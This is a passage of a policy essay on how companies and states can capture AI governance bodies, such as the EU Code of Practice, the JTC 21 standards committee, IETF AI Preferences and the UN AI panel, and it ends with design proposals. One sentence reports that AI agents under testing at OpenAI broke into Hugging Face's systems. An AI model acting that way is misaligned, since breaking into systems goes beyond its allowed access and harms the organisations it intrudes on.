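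Of the four routes to capture, this is closest to money, because the companies threatened to withhold something the organisers needed. Meta carried out its threat and did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Smaller groups also got worn out. Many had one or two people to follow the whole process and short deadlines for long drafts. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed because they feared the text would get weaker without them. On the companies' side, a lobby paper filed with the German parliament, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, calls the Code overly prescriptive and says members of civil society led the working groups. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* notes that complaints came from both directions to the end. This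 doesn't show that the drafters had found the right balance, because complaining is easy and both sides had an incentive to do it.

A less visible influence may have come from three consultancies the Commission hired to support the process. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the firms reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. All three had ties to model providers, and the lead firm, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while it was doing the work. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the campaigners took this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Nobody has shown that a summary was slanted, but a thousand people's comments reached thirteen experts partly through firms whose clients had a stake in the result, and the commenters had no way to check how the firms handled them.

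### Standards for high-risk AI

The standards under the AI Act come from a system in which national bodies vote, and a fight over Microsoft's document format showed how quickly such bodies can fill with new members. In 2007 Microsoft wanted ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, to adopt its Office file format, Office Open XML. In Sweden 23 extra members joined the standards institute, some only a day before it voted, according to BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007). A place in the working group cost about $2,500, and Krantz's *Hijacked OOXML vote* lists newcomers' ties to Microsoft. Microsoft blamed a single employee who had emailed business partners. The institute annulled its yes vote, officially because one member had voted twice. Meanwhile 23 countries joined the ISO committee in charge, and many members upgraded to full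 voting status in the last weeks, as *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* describes. The format still failed its first ballot. In April 2008 an amended version passed by 24 votes to 8, with 9 abstentions (Mara, *Office Open XML Officially Approved as International Standard*, 2008). It would have failed with nine fewer yes votes. Some of the support was surely sincere, and the US standards institute NIST backed the amended text because of the changes. But the committee's other work then stalled.

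The AI Act's standards cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or run critical infrastructure. The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is doing the work. Once the Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it counts as complying with the matching part of the law. Earlier standards of this kind covered risks such as how easily a toy catches fire, while these also have to cover discrimination.

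CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, so for *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and similar sources and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The sample is far from complete, since CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025) counts more than 300 experts at a meeting in May 2025. The sample also probably overstates the share of consultants, who have a commercial reason to advertise their membership.

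In January 2025 the European Commission accepted that industry supplied the majority. In February 2026, answering an inquiry by the Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. Both statements could be true, for example if the survey counted consultants as independents. Counting them that way in the campaigners' own sample would reduce industry's share to 38%. Outsiders can't check, because the survey results are on an internal platform and the membership list there doesn't give people's employers.

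The Commission's main defence is that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes industry expertise, and that companies will use the standards. That is fair, since a standard for testing AI should involve people who test AI. But it does not explain why CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or employer when they use what they heard in meetings. IETF authors, by contrast, usually state their employers on the documents they write.

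The secrecy matters because headcounts can understate a company's influence or overstate how many independent participants agree. US companies and civil society each had about 13 people in the sample. But the companies can join the national committee of every country where they have an office, and only the national bodies vote. Four publicly funded groups, which speak for small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, take part without a vote. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands with very similar opinions, who turned out to "all have the same line manager". This gives an employer much of the benefit of a Sybil attack, using real people instead of fake identities. The national committees are not balanced either. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society, and 30 of the Dutch committee's 52 came from industry.

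An officer on one national committee estimated that twenty people follow the work and that at most five write the standards. The most revealing dispute was therefore about whose text to start from. Many JTC 21 projects borrow from international standards. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify an editor for seven of those standards, and six of the seven editors worked for companies. Large US companies pushed for one of the international standards, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI, to serve as the quality standard for the Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international version and was also the editor of JTC 21's version.

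The attempt failed. The ISO text treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is about risk to people's health, safety and rights. An expert on both committees said the ISO definition would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line and keep only what fitted. The argument delayed the work by more than a year, and some participants suspected that large companies were happy about this.

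JTC 21 is therefore mainly an example of capture by supplying labour, though there is also some scope for winning votes through national committees. Control of drafting mattered more than the number of participants, and would have mattered even more if the Commission could not refuse a finished standard. Consumer and trade union representatives said they too had improved drafts, and the group for small firms chairs the working group on risk and quality management.

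Because of the delay, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to set up a small group of already-active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. They also cut the number of stages before publication. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus, and MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* reports that people leading work on several of the standards asked for the old procedure back. A shorter process gives opponents less opportunity to wear others out, but a small drafting group leaves the last edits to a few people, most likely those whose employers let them work on standards nearly full time.

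The European Ombudsman's inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the work, reviews each standard before accepting it and is trying to involve more of civil society. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) still urges the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The campaigners had wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI. That is a good reason not to ban people with conflicts, but members could still publish who they work for, and consultants could name their clients.

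Karen Yeung and her colleague Shaw go further in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, proposing that the Commission itself preside over standards for digital products that attract serious political disagreement. This would give a public body control of the drafting, but the Code of Practice showed that companies can get concessions from independent drafters too.

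### What websites can say to AI companies

Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. The IETF's AI Preferences group wants to give sites a shared vocabulary for saying how AI companies may use their content, such as whether they may train models on it. Obeying robots.txt is voluntary, and obeying these signals would be too. However, signatories of the EU's Code have promised to follow robots.txt, so an extension of it could acquire some legal weight in Europe.

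AI and search companies, publishers and advocates of an open web all take part in this group, and editing is shared more evenly than at JTC 21. Martin Thomson of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, co-edits both of the group's documents. He works on the vocabulary with an editor from a digital policy nonprofit, and on the technical method for attaching it to content with an editor from Google.

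The group held a last call on its drafts but failed to reach consensus. Two terms, "search" and "ai-output", had caused most of the trouble. In the case of "search", publishers feared that refusing AI training would remove them from search results, and most depend on appearing there. One participant pointed out that search engines now use AI throughout, so no AI-free search remains to exempt. The term "ai-output" would have covered the use of a page in an AI system's answers. It had looked promising at a meeting in Zurich but then failed under criticism.

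By March 2026 the chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, had removed the most contentious terms and were aiming for what they called a minimum viable product (IETF, 2026). The remaining terms mostly concerned training. Participants disagreed about whether fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, should count as producing one. They largely agreed not to define models by size, since smaller ones keep getting more capable. Rules for AI summaries, publishers' most pressing worry, had been moved to a list of things to propose again later. In the minutes of the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026), one participant calls these rules "the central issue", and another warns that an AI answer that attributes something false to a publisher can damage its reputation.

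When a group like this fails to agree, nothing changes, which suits whoever is already using the content. A company that wanted no signal would not need many participants or the editor's chair. It could keep pointing out problems with each proposal, and because the terms are so hard to define, the problems would be real. Doing this deliberately would be a way of exhausting the opposition, but no evidence of intent has emerged, and the objections to "ai-output" may have been correct. Following the IETF's principle of individual participation, the minutes list speakers without their employers, which makes it hard for outsiders to see who opposed what.

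The power to withhold agreement mattered more here than control of the drafts, and the number of participants did not affect the outcome. AI companies would have that power even if the group took votes, because a signal is useless if they refuse to read it. The chairs complained that the group made progress at its special meetings but little between them. The next special meeting was to last three days in Toronto. People could join remotely, but three days are easier to spare for someone whose employer counts the time as work.

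### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study and recommend good practice. They promised a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors, and nonprofits eventually outnumbered companies among the members. It was the most balanced of these processes by headcount.

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It said the Partnership had been useful for discussion but had not changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically, and that civil society's role was shrinking. The two also increasingly disagreed on policy. Access Now wanted bans on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. The Partnership was unlikely to demand them because it worked by consensus and its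 members included companies that sell such technology.

Companies had a mild form of influence over the Partnership through money. They funded it at the start and could lend their names to it without accepting any obligation. Calling this capture would be a stretch, because the Partnership made no binding decisions for them to distort. It has since published detailed guidance on synthetic media and on releasing powerful models, some of it after inviting public comment, and its members may have learned something from writing it. But a nonprofit that won every argument there would still have had to persuade each company separately to act on the result. Making more submissions or drafting text was therefore of little use to Access Now, and leaving was its strongest option.

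### Signs of AI-written input

Nobody appears to have reported a flood of AI-written contributions in any of the four processes. For the two European ones, this is weak evidence that none occurred, because outsiders have not seen most of the feedback on the Code, and CEN and CENELEC keep JTC 21's working documents confidential. Entry rules probably help prevent such a flood, though. The Commission approved organisations before they could join the Code's working groups, and JTC 21's experts need a national standards body to appoint them, so inventing a hundred participants would be difficult. The only suspiciously similar texts to come to light were the lobby papers from Google and Microsoft, which the companies could have coordinated without a language model.

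The AI Preferences group has an open mailing list and is the most exposed of the four. The clearest AI-written text in its records comes from the IETF itself, which supplies an automatic summary, *Session Summary* (2026), alongside the official human-written minutes of the March 2026 meeting. A note at the top warns that AI generated the summary and that it may be inaccurate. The summary gives the wrong meeting number, 119 instead of 125, and names one of the three categories of use cases differently from the minutes. But it is fuller than the minutes, which omit the failed last call that led to the restart.

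## What does the record imply for the AI governance bodies now proposed?

Several newer AI bodies, some of them only proposed, have a broader scope than the European processes or the IETF's AI Preferences group. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, and has made the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) permanent. Californian legislators have considered private organisations that would certify AI developers, and some internet veterans have asked whether AI needs its own ICANN or IETF.

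### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and write an annual report on existing research. The panel sets no rules (UNRIC, *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*). The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires an open call for candidates, after which the Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first panel, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (WTOP, *UN approves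 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

Nobody can gain votes on this panel by inventing members. Its limit on affiliations, like the IETF's two-per-employer rule, restricts each company but not a whole industry. Tony Oweke, who previously represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big US technology firms. Whether those four matter depends on how the panel approves its reports, which the resolution doesn't specify. If approval needed consensus, one member could hold out, but blocking a two-thirds vote would take 14. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed aiming for consensus with a two-thirds vote as the fallback,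 though for a separate council that would approve the panel's work.

An outside actor may find it easier to influence the panel by lending it staff than by winning its votes. The panel's members have other jobs and must report every year, whereas the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment. Anyone who lends them staff could affect what they read and how they summarise it. An actor could also influence the panel without contacting it, by funding research, because the panel only synthesises existing studies. Industry already funds much of the research on AI. Language models make it easier to produce many plausible studies that all point the same way, and the panel's forty part-time experts would have to work out which ones deserve attention.

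The resolution gave the panel no budget of its own, so it relies on the UN's existing resources and on voluntary contributions that must be public. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* notes that three high-income governments and a private fund built on technology wealth finance a body that warns about concentrated AI power. The worry about appearances is fair, but the funding doesn't show that any funder changed the report's wording. Publishing each member's interests would make such influence easier to check, and the European Medicines Agency already does this for its experts in a searchable database.

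Nobody could stall the panel with lawsuits in a local court, as Cloud Innovation did to AFRINIC, because the UN has legal immunity. But the General Assembly can reconsider the panel's mandate in a 2027 review, so an unhappy company or state could lobby governments to end it.

The panel is also vulnerable to haste. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's first short brief in September, and the brief came out as an "advance unedited version". It dealt with AI agents that, during testing at OpenAI, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Oweke says such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. When a brief concerns one company's failure, readers have a particular reason to want to know which panel members work for that company or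 its competitors.

### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments and everyone else. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *FAQ* gives over 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 participants. Participants do not negotiate or vote at the Dialogue. Its two co-chairs, ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia, summarized the discussion in writing.

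The organisers spent eight months gathering views through regional and online consultations and a portal that received 1,532 written submissions. On the portal they asked set questions, including what would make the Dialogue a success, and limited each answer to 300 words. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called for agreed "red lines" for unacceptable uses of AI. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted industry to take part "on equal footing with governments".

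The word limit was a sensible defence, whether or not the organisers had AI in mind. If all 1,532 submissions had used 300 words on a single question, staff would have had about 460,000 words to read, which would take 31 hours at 250 words a minute. A secretariat can manage that. But the limit does not cap the number of submissions, and a model can write 300 words in seconds. If the next round drew ten times as many submissions, staff would need 310 hours to read the answers to one question, and would probably ask a model to summarise them.

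Counting submissions would be even less safe. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) found it striking that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share. Both figures are encouraging, and nobody appears to have questioned them, but a future organiser could easily change such figures unless somebody checks who the senders are.

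An actor could gain most by influencing the summary, since there are no votes to win. The co-chairs reduced the whole process to 18 pages in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Aneja and Gupta thought it was unclear how much participants' suggestions would affect the result. The UN has published the submissions, so outsiders can at least compare them with the summary. The Dialogue also names the organisations that helped pay for participants from developing countries, including two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry. A travel grant is a small favour and gives the funder little influence over a non-binding text.

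The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will matter more. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that these will feed into a review of the UN's digital agreements in September 2027. Once governments are negotiating the wording, a small charity may struggle to gain access to the talks, while a large company can lobby in many capitals at once. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions had already complained about limited direct contact with governments in Geneva. AI can help such groups analyse drafts and write proposals, but it can't get them meetings with governments.

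### The permanent IGF

The coalitions also want the new co-chairs to consult people at the IGF, which falls about midway between the two Dialogues. That would give the IGF, which has no decision-making power, indirect influence on an agreement between governments.

Amin Dayekh, a network engineer, thinks this kind of link is dangerous. In CircleID's *Why the IGF Now Sits at the Fault Line*, he argues that the IGF's inability to endorse anything was a safeguard, because nobody could claim that it spoke for the internet. He says that with the IGF permanently in the UN, governments could settle a policy elsewhere, present it at the IGF and describe it as widely supported, which he calls "procedural laundering". He gives no example of a government doing this at the IGF, so it remains a prediction, but the broadband companies paid for millions of comments in 2017 for much the same reason.

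Joanna Kulesza, a law professor, argues in CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026) that governments increasingly make the rules through security policy and criminal law, and that the IGF has become a place for dialogue and legitimation. If she is right, a company or state that captured the IGF would gain little except the appearance of support.

The IGF's weak point is the labour of choosing sessions and writing up what people said, since it has no votes to win or contracts to litigate over. AI makes session proposals easier to write, so the advisory group that helps plan the programme may have more of them to read. AI also makes it tempting to have a model write the report of a discussion, and a model can easily turn disagreement into bland consensus.

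### Private verifiers

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, used the word "multistakeholder" for something quite different. The original bill would have created private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations", which would have worked roughly like this:

1. An organisation would send the state's attorney general a plan for judging whether AI developers control serious risks.
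2. The attorney general would designate suitable organisations for a limited period and could withdraw the designation.
3. A developer could choose to have one of them certify its model.
4. If someone later sued the developer over an injury, the certificate would help its defence.

Later versions of the idea call such bodies independent verification organisations. These private verifiers may be able to hire technical staff more easily than a government agency, and competing verifiers could try different tests. The legal protection also gives developers a reason to take part that a purely voluntary code does not.

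The obvious weakness is funding, because if developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict verifier will lose customers to a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had this conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the firms that issued securities paid for the ratings. If only one of four verifiers were lenient, every developer could go to it, and nobody would need to bribe a verifier or pack its board. The attorney general could stop this by withdrawing the lenient verifier's designation, but only after noticing the problem.

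Lawsuits could also push verifiers toward leniency. A rich developer might sue a verifier that refused it a certificate, much as a rich member sued AFRINIC, while a certificate would make it harder for an injured person to sue the developer. Verifiers would also struggle to hire independent staff, because the people who know most about testing advanced models often work for the companies that build them. A developer could use AI to produce thousands of pages of safety documents with almost no effort. The verifier would have to read them or trust a model to do so, unless it could insist on short documents and direct access for its own tests.

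### An ICANN or an IETF for AI

The Global Network Initiative's *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* complains that many people who shape AI governance know little about how the internet's institutions developed. People who know that history disagree about its lessons. In February 2026 Chris McElroy, a veteran of ICANN working groups, asked in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* whether AI needs an "IETF for Weights", a body that would standardise the numbers that make up a trained model.

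In the comments, Mark Datysgeld gave a good reason for doubting that an ICANN for AI would work. Domain names work everywhere only if everyone uses the same central list, so whoever controls that list can enforce rules. AI has no such list, and anyone can copy a model with downloadable weights, retrain it and run it on a graphics card at home. This makes an AI body harder to capture, but only because it would have less power. McElroy answered that governments and large companies usually find a way to favour the large companies.

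The closest thing AI has to a central point of control is the supply of advanced chips. The think tank CFG told the UN Dialogue that TSMC makes most of them, that ASML is the only supplier of one type of machine needed to make them, and that Nvidia controls most of the market for AI processors. A body that could cut off chips would have power over anyone training a very large model, though not over someone running a small one. Every government and AI company would therefore have a strong reason to capture it.

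An IETF for AI would be more practical for setting standards that let systems work together, such as how one company's AI agents identify themselves to another's, and would do less for safety. Engineers can usually test whether two programs work together, and both companies want them to, but there is no comparably simple test for whether a model is safe enough to release. The body would also have the IETF's existing weaknesses, including its reliance on employers for labour and the time it takes to read AI-written messages.

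### Mok and Bekele

Charles Mok, a Stanford research scholar who also serves on ICANN's nominating committee, replied to McElroy in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*. He thinks ICANN grew out of unusually good conditions: the US government wanted to hand over control, the engineers had spent years debating how to run the network, and fees on domain names paid for an open institution. He writes that nobody wants "one world, one AI", and that AI governance instead begins with heavy corporate capture in the United States and state control of companies in China, with little room for civil society in either. He concludes from the internet's example that people outside big companies and governments should share power.

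Sophia Bekele, whose company applied to run the .africa domain, responded by citing ICANN's independent review cases in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*. Outside arbitrators found that ICANN's board had broken its bylaws in her case. She then sued, but the court refused to hear her claims because her lawyers had told the arbitrators that she had nowhere else to bring them. In another case, an applicant for .inc, .llc and .llp won its review and $235,000 in fees but did not get the domains. The review over .persiangulf ended in 2026, after eleven years, because the company that brought it had ceased to exist in 2018. Bekele also cites Namecheap's case over .org prices. She concludes that AI needs a new institution that can examine misconduct and give developing countries a real share in writing the rules.

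Her long dispute with ICANN gives her a stake in the argument, but the outcomes she lists are hard to dismiss, and they show that winning a review at ICANN often changes little. They are weaker evidence of capture, because a board can also break its rules through carelessness or stubbornness. A list of disputes can't show how often ICANN gets things right, either.

Mok and Bekele agree more than their articles suggest. Bekele thought Mok was offering ICANN as a template. He replied in the comments that he had meant the opposite, and she pointed to a 2024 post in which he had called it a "potential model". They mainly disagree about how much inclusion is worth. Mok values civil society having had a place at ICANN from the start, while Bekele thinks a place means little without a remedy. The cases support both of them. Namecheap won before a panel and got a proper explanation, but no change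 to the contract. Participants who think the UN Dialogue's co-chairs misreported their views have no comparable panel to go to.

### Should governments lead?

The main argument for government-led bodies is that governments can compel companies to act. California's attorney general probably stopped the sale of .org after petitions had failed to. The European Commission rejected an international standard that large US companies wanted to use under the AI Act. AI companies can refuse to sign a code or ignore a website's signal, but they can't lawfully ignore a statute. The UN also has a legitimacy that no private body can match, since every country has a seat, and nobody can use AI to create fake member states.

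But states also capture institutions. The NSA got a random number generator with a probable back door into an American standard. In 2000 Japan's telecommunications ministry supported a campaign that won an ICANN board seat. China's government backed New IP at the ITU. Governments must also approve the climate panel's summaries, and Oweke reports that getting this approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. This helps explain why richer countries insisted on keeping governments away from the AI panel's reports, while developing countries wanted governments to have a somewhat larger role.

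A body made up only of governments would also be open to whatever influence companies have over those governments at home. Mok's description of US policy as a way of achieving corporate capture is too sweeping, but Google and Microsoft lobbied for changes to the EU's Code of Practice without having a vote in Brussels. Mixed arrangements look better than purely multistakeholder or purely governmental ones. Experts and the public can debate the content, and a public authority with legal powers can then accept or reject the result and give reasons. The authority needs as much scrutiny as the companies.

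### Where the comparison breaks down

Internet bodies have faced well-resourced opponents, but companies have much more money at stake in AI. The .org registry was priced at $1.13 billion. A rule that delayed an advanced model could plausibly cost its developer far more than that, so the developer could justify spending more to block the rule. A safeguard that deterred a domain name investor may not deter an AI developer.

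AI also has far fewer dominant companies. Participants in an IGF workshop contrasted this concentration with the internet's decentralised design (Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice*). Hundreds of network operators and equipment makers can resist a protocol that favours one of them. A handful of AI developers can share an interest in weaker rules, and Olson's argument suggests that so small a group will organise easily. But a regulator can also watch a few companies more easily than many.

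Voluntary adoption limits the damage from a captured internet standards body, but it can't protect people from a captured AI safety body in the same way. If a company captures an IETF group and gets a bad protocol published, other companies can decline to use it. But the companies that an AI safety rule restricts decide whether to adopt it, and the people who would suffer from a weak rule have no chance to decline it. If a company captured a body that certifies AI products, the body's certificate could protect a dangerous product from lawsuits.

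Capture is also harder to define at a body like the UN Dialogue, because its participants disagree about the public interest. EJIL: Talk! reports that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Critics of the EU's Code could cite the AI Act, but critics of the Dialogue's "common understandings" would have only a broad list of themes to cite.

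### Design choices

A body that votes should give one vote to each participant it can identify, and let participants see who will vote in their name. AFRINIC's second election in 2025 succeeded under this rule. The body can still let anyone comment.

Limits on seats should apply to whole interest groups as well as single employers, but the UN panel's limit doesn't cover interest groups. On the EU's standards committee, people from seven countries turned out to have the same manager. An AI body could cap the share of seats held by the industry it oversees, count consultants according to their clients, and publish its members' interests.

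Someone other than the regulated companies should pay for part of the drafting. This option is the most expensive and probably the most neglected. A few salaried editors working for the public would have changed the balance at the EU's standards committee, which borrowed from texts edited mostly by company employees. A body that can't afford editors can at least name its drafters and their employers.

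AI governance bodies should limit the length of written input and answer its arguments instead of counting submissions. Fake comments made the FCC's totals useless, and AFRINIC's co-chairs reached a sound decision in 2026 by ignoring how many accounts had objected. The Dialogue's 300-word limit is a good start, but its secretariat should also link each point in the summary to the submissions it came from, so that people can correct mistakes before governments start to negotiate. Outsiders had no way to check the handling of comments on the EU's Code like this, and consultancies with ties to AI companies helped process them.

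Rules should also say what happens if talks fail. AI companies had an advantage in negotiations over the EU's Code and in the IETF's AI Preferences group because they could withhold agreement. If a reasonably strict default took effect on a fixed date, companies could no longer win by delaying. The default would need a legislature's backing, and because a badly written default could do harm, the governance body should be able to replace it later.

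A public authority should assign a private verifier to each developer and collect the fee. A certificate should not block lawsuits from injured people, because courts are one of the few outside checks that have worked. The authority should also defend verifiers whom developers sue for refusing a certificate.

People who lose unfairly need an appeal that can change the result, with strict time limits on both sides. Bekele's cases show what happens without an effective remedy, and Cloud Innovation's lawsuits against AFRINIC show what a rich litigant can do when proceedings have no limits. A backup operator, like the one in the draft rules for address registries, would keep essential work going during a dispute.

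Finally, before the body opens, the founders should pay a few people to work out how they would capture it. ICANN's stress tests found a gap in its rules this way. The testers should have AI agents, a large hypothetical budget and no loyalty to the people who wrote the rules. They should repeat the exercise every year or so, because a rule that works only because abusing it is tedious can stop working when a new AI model comes out.
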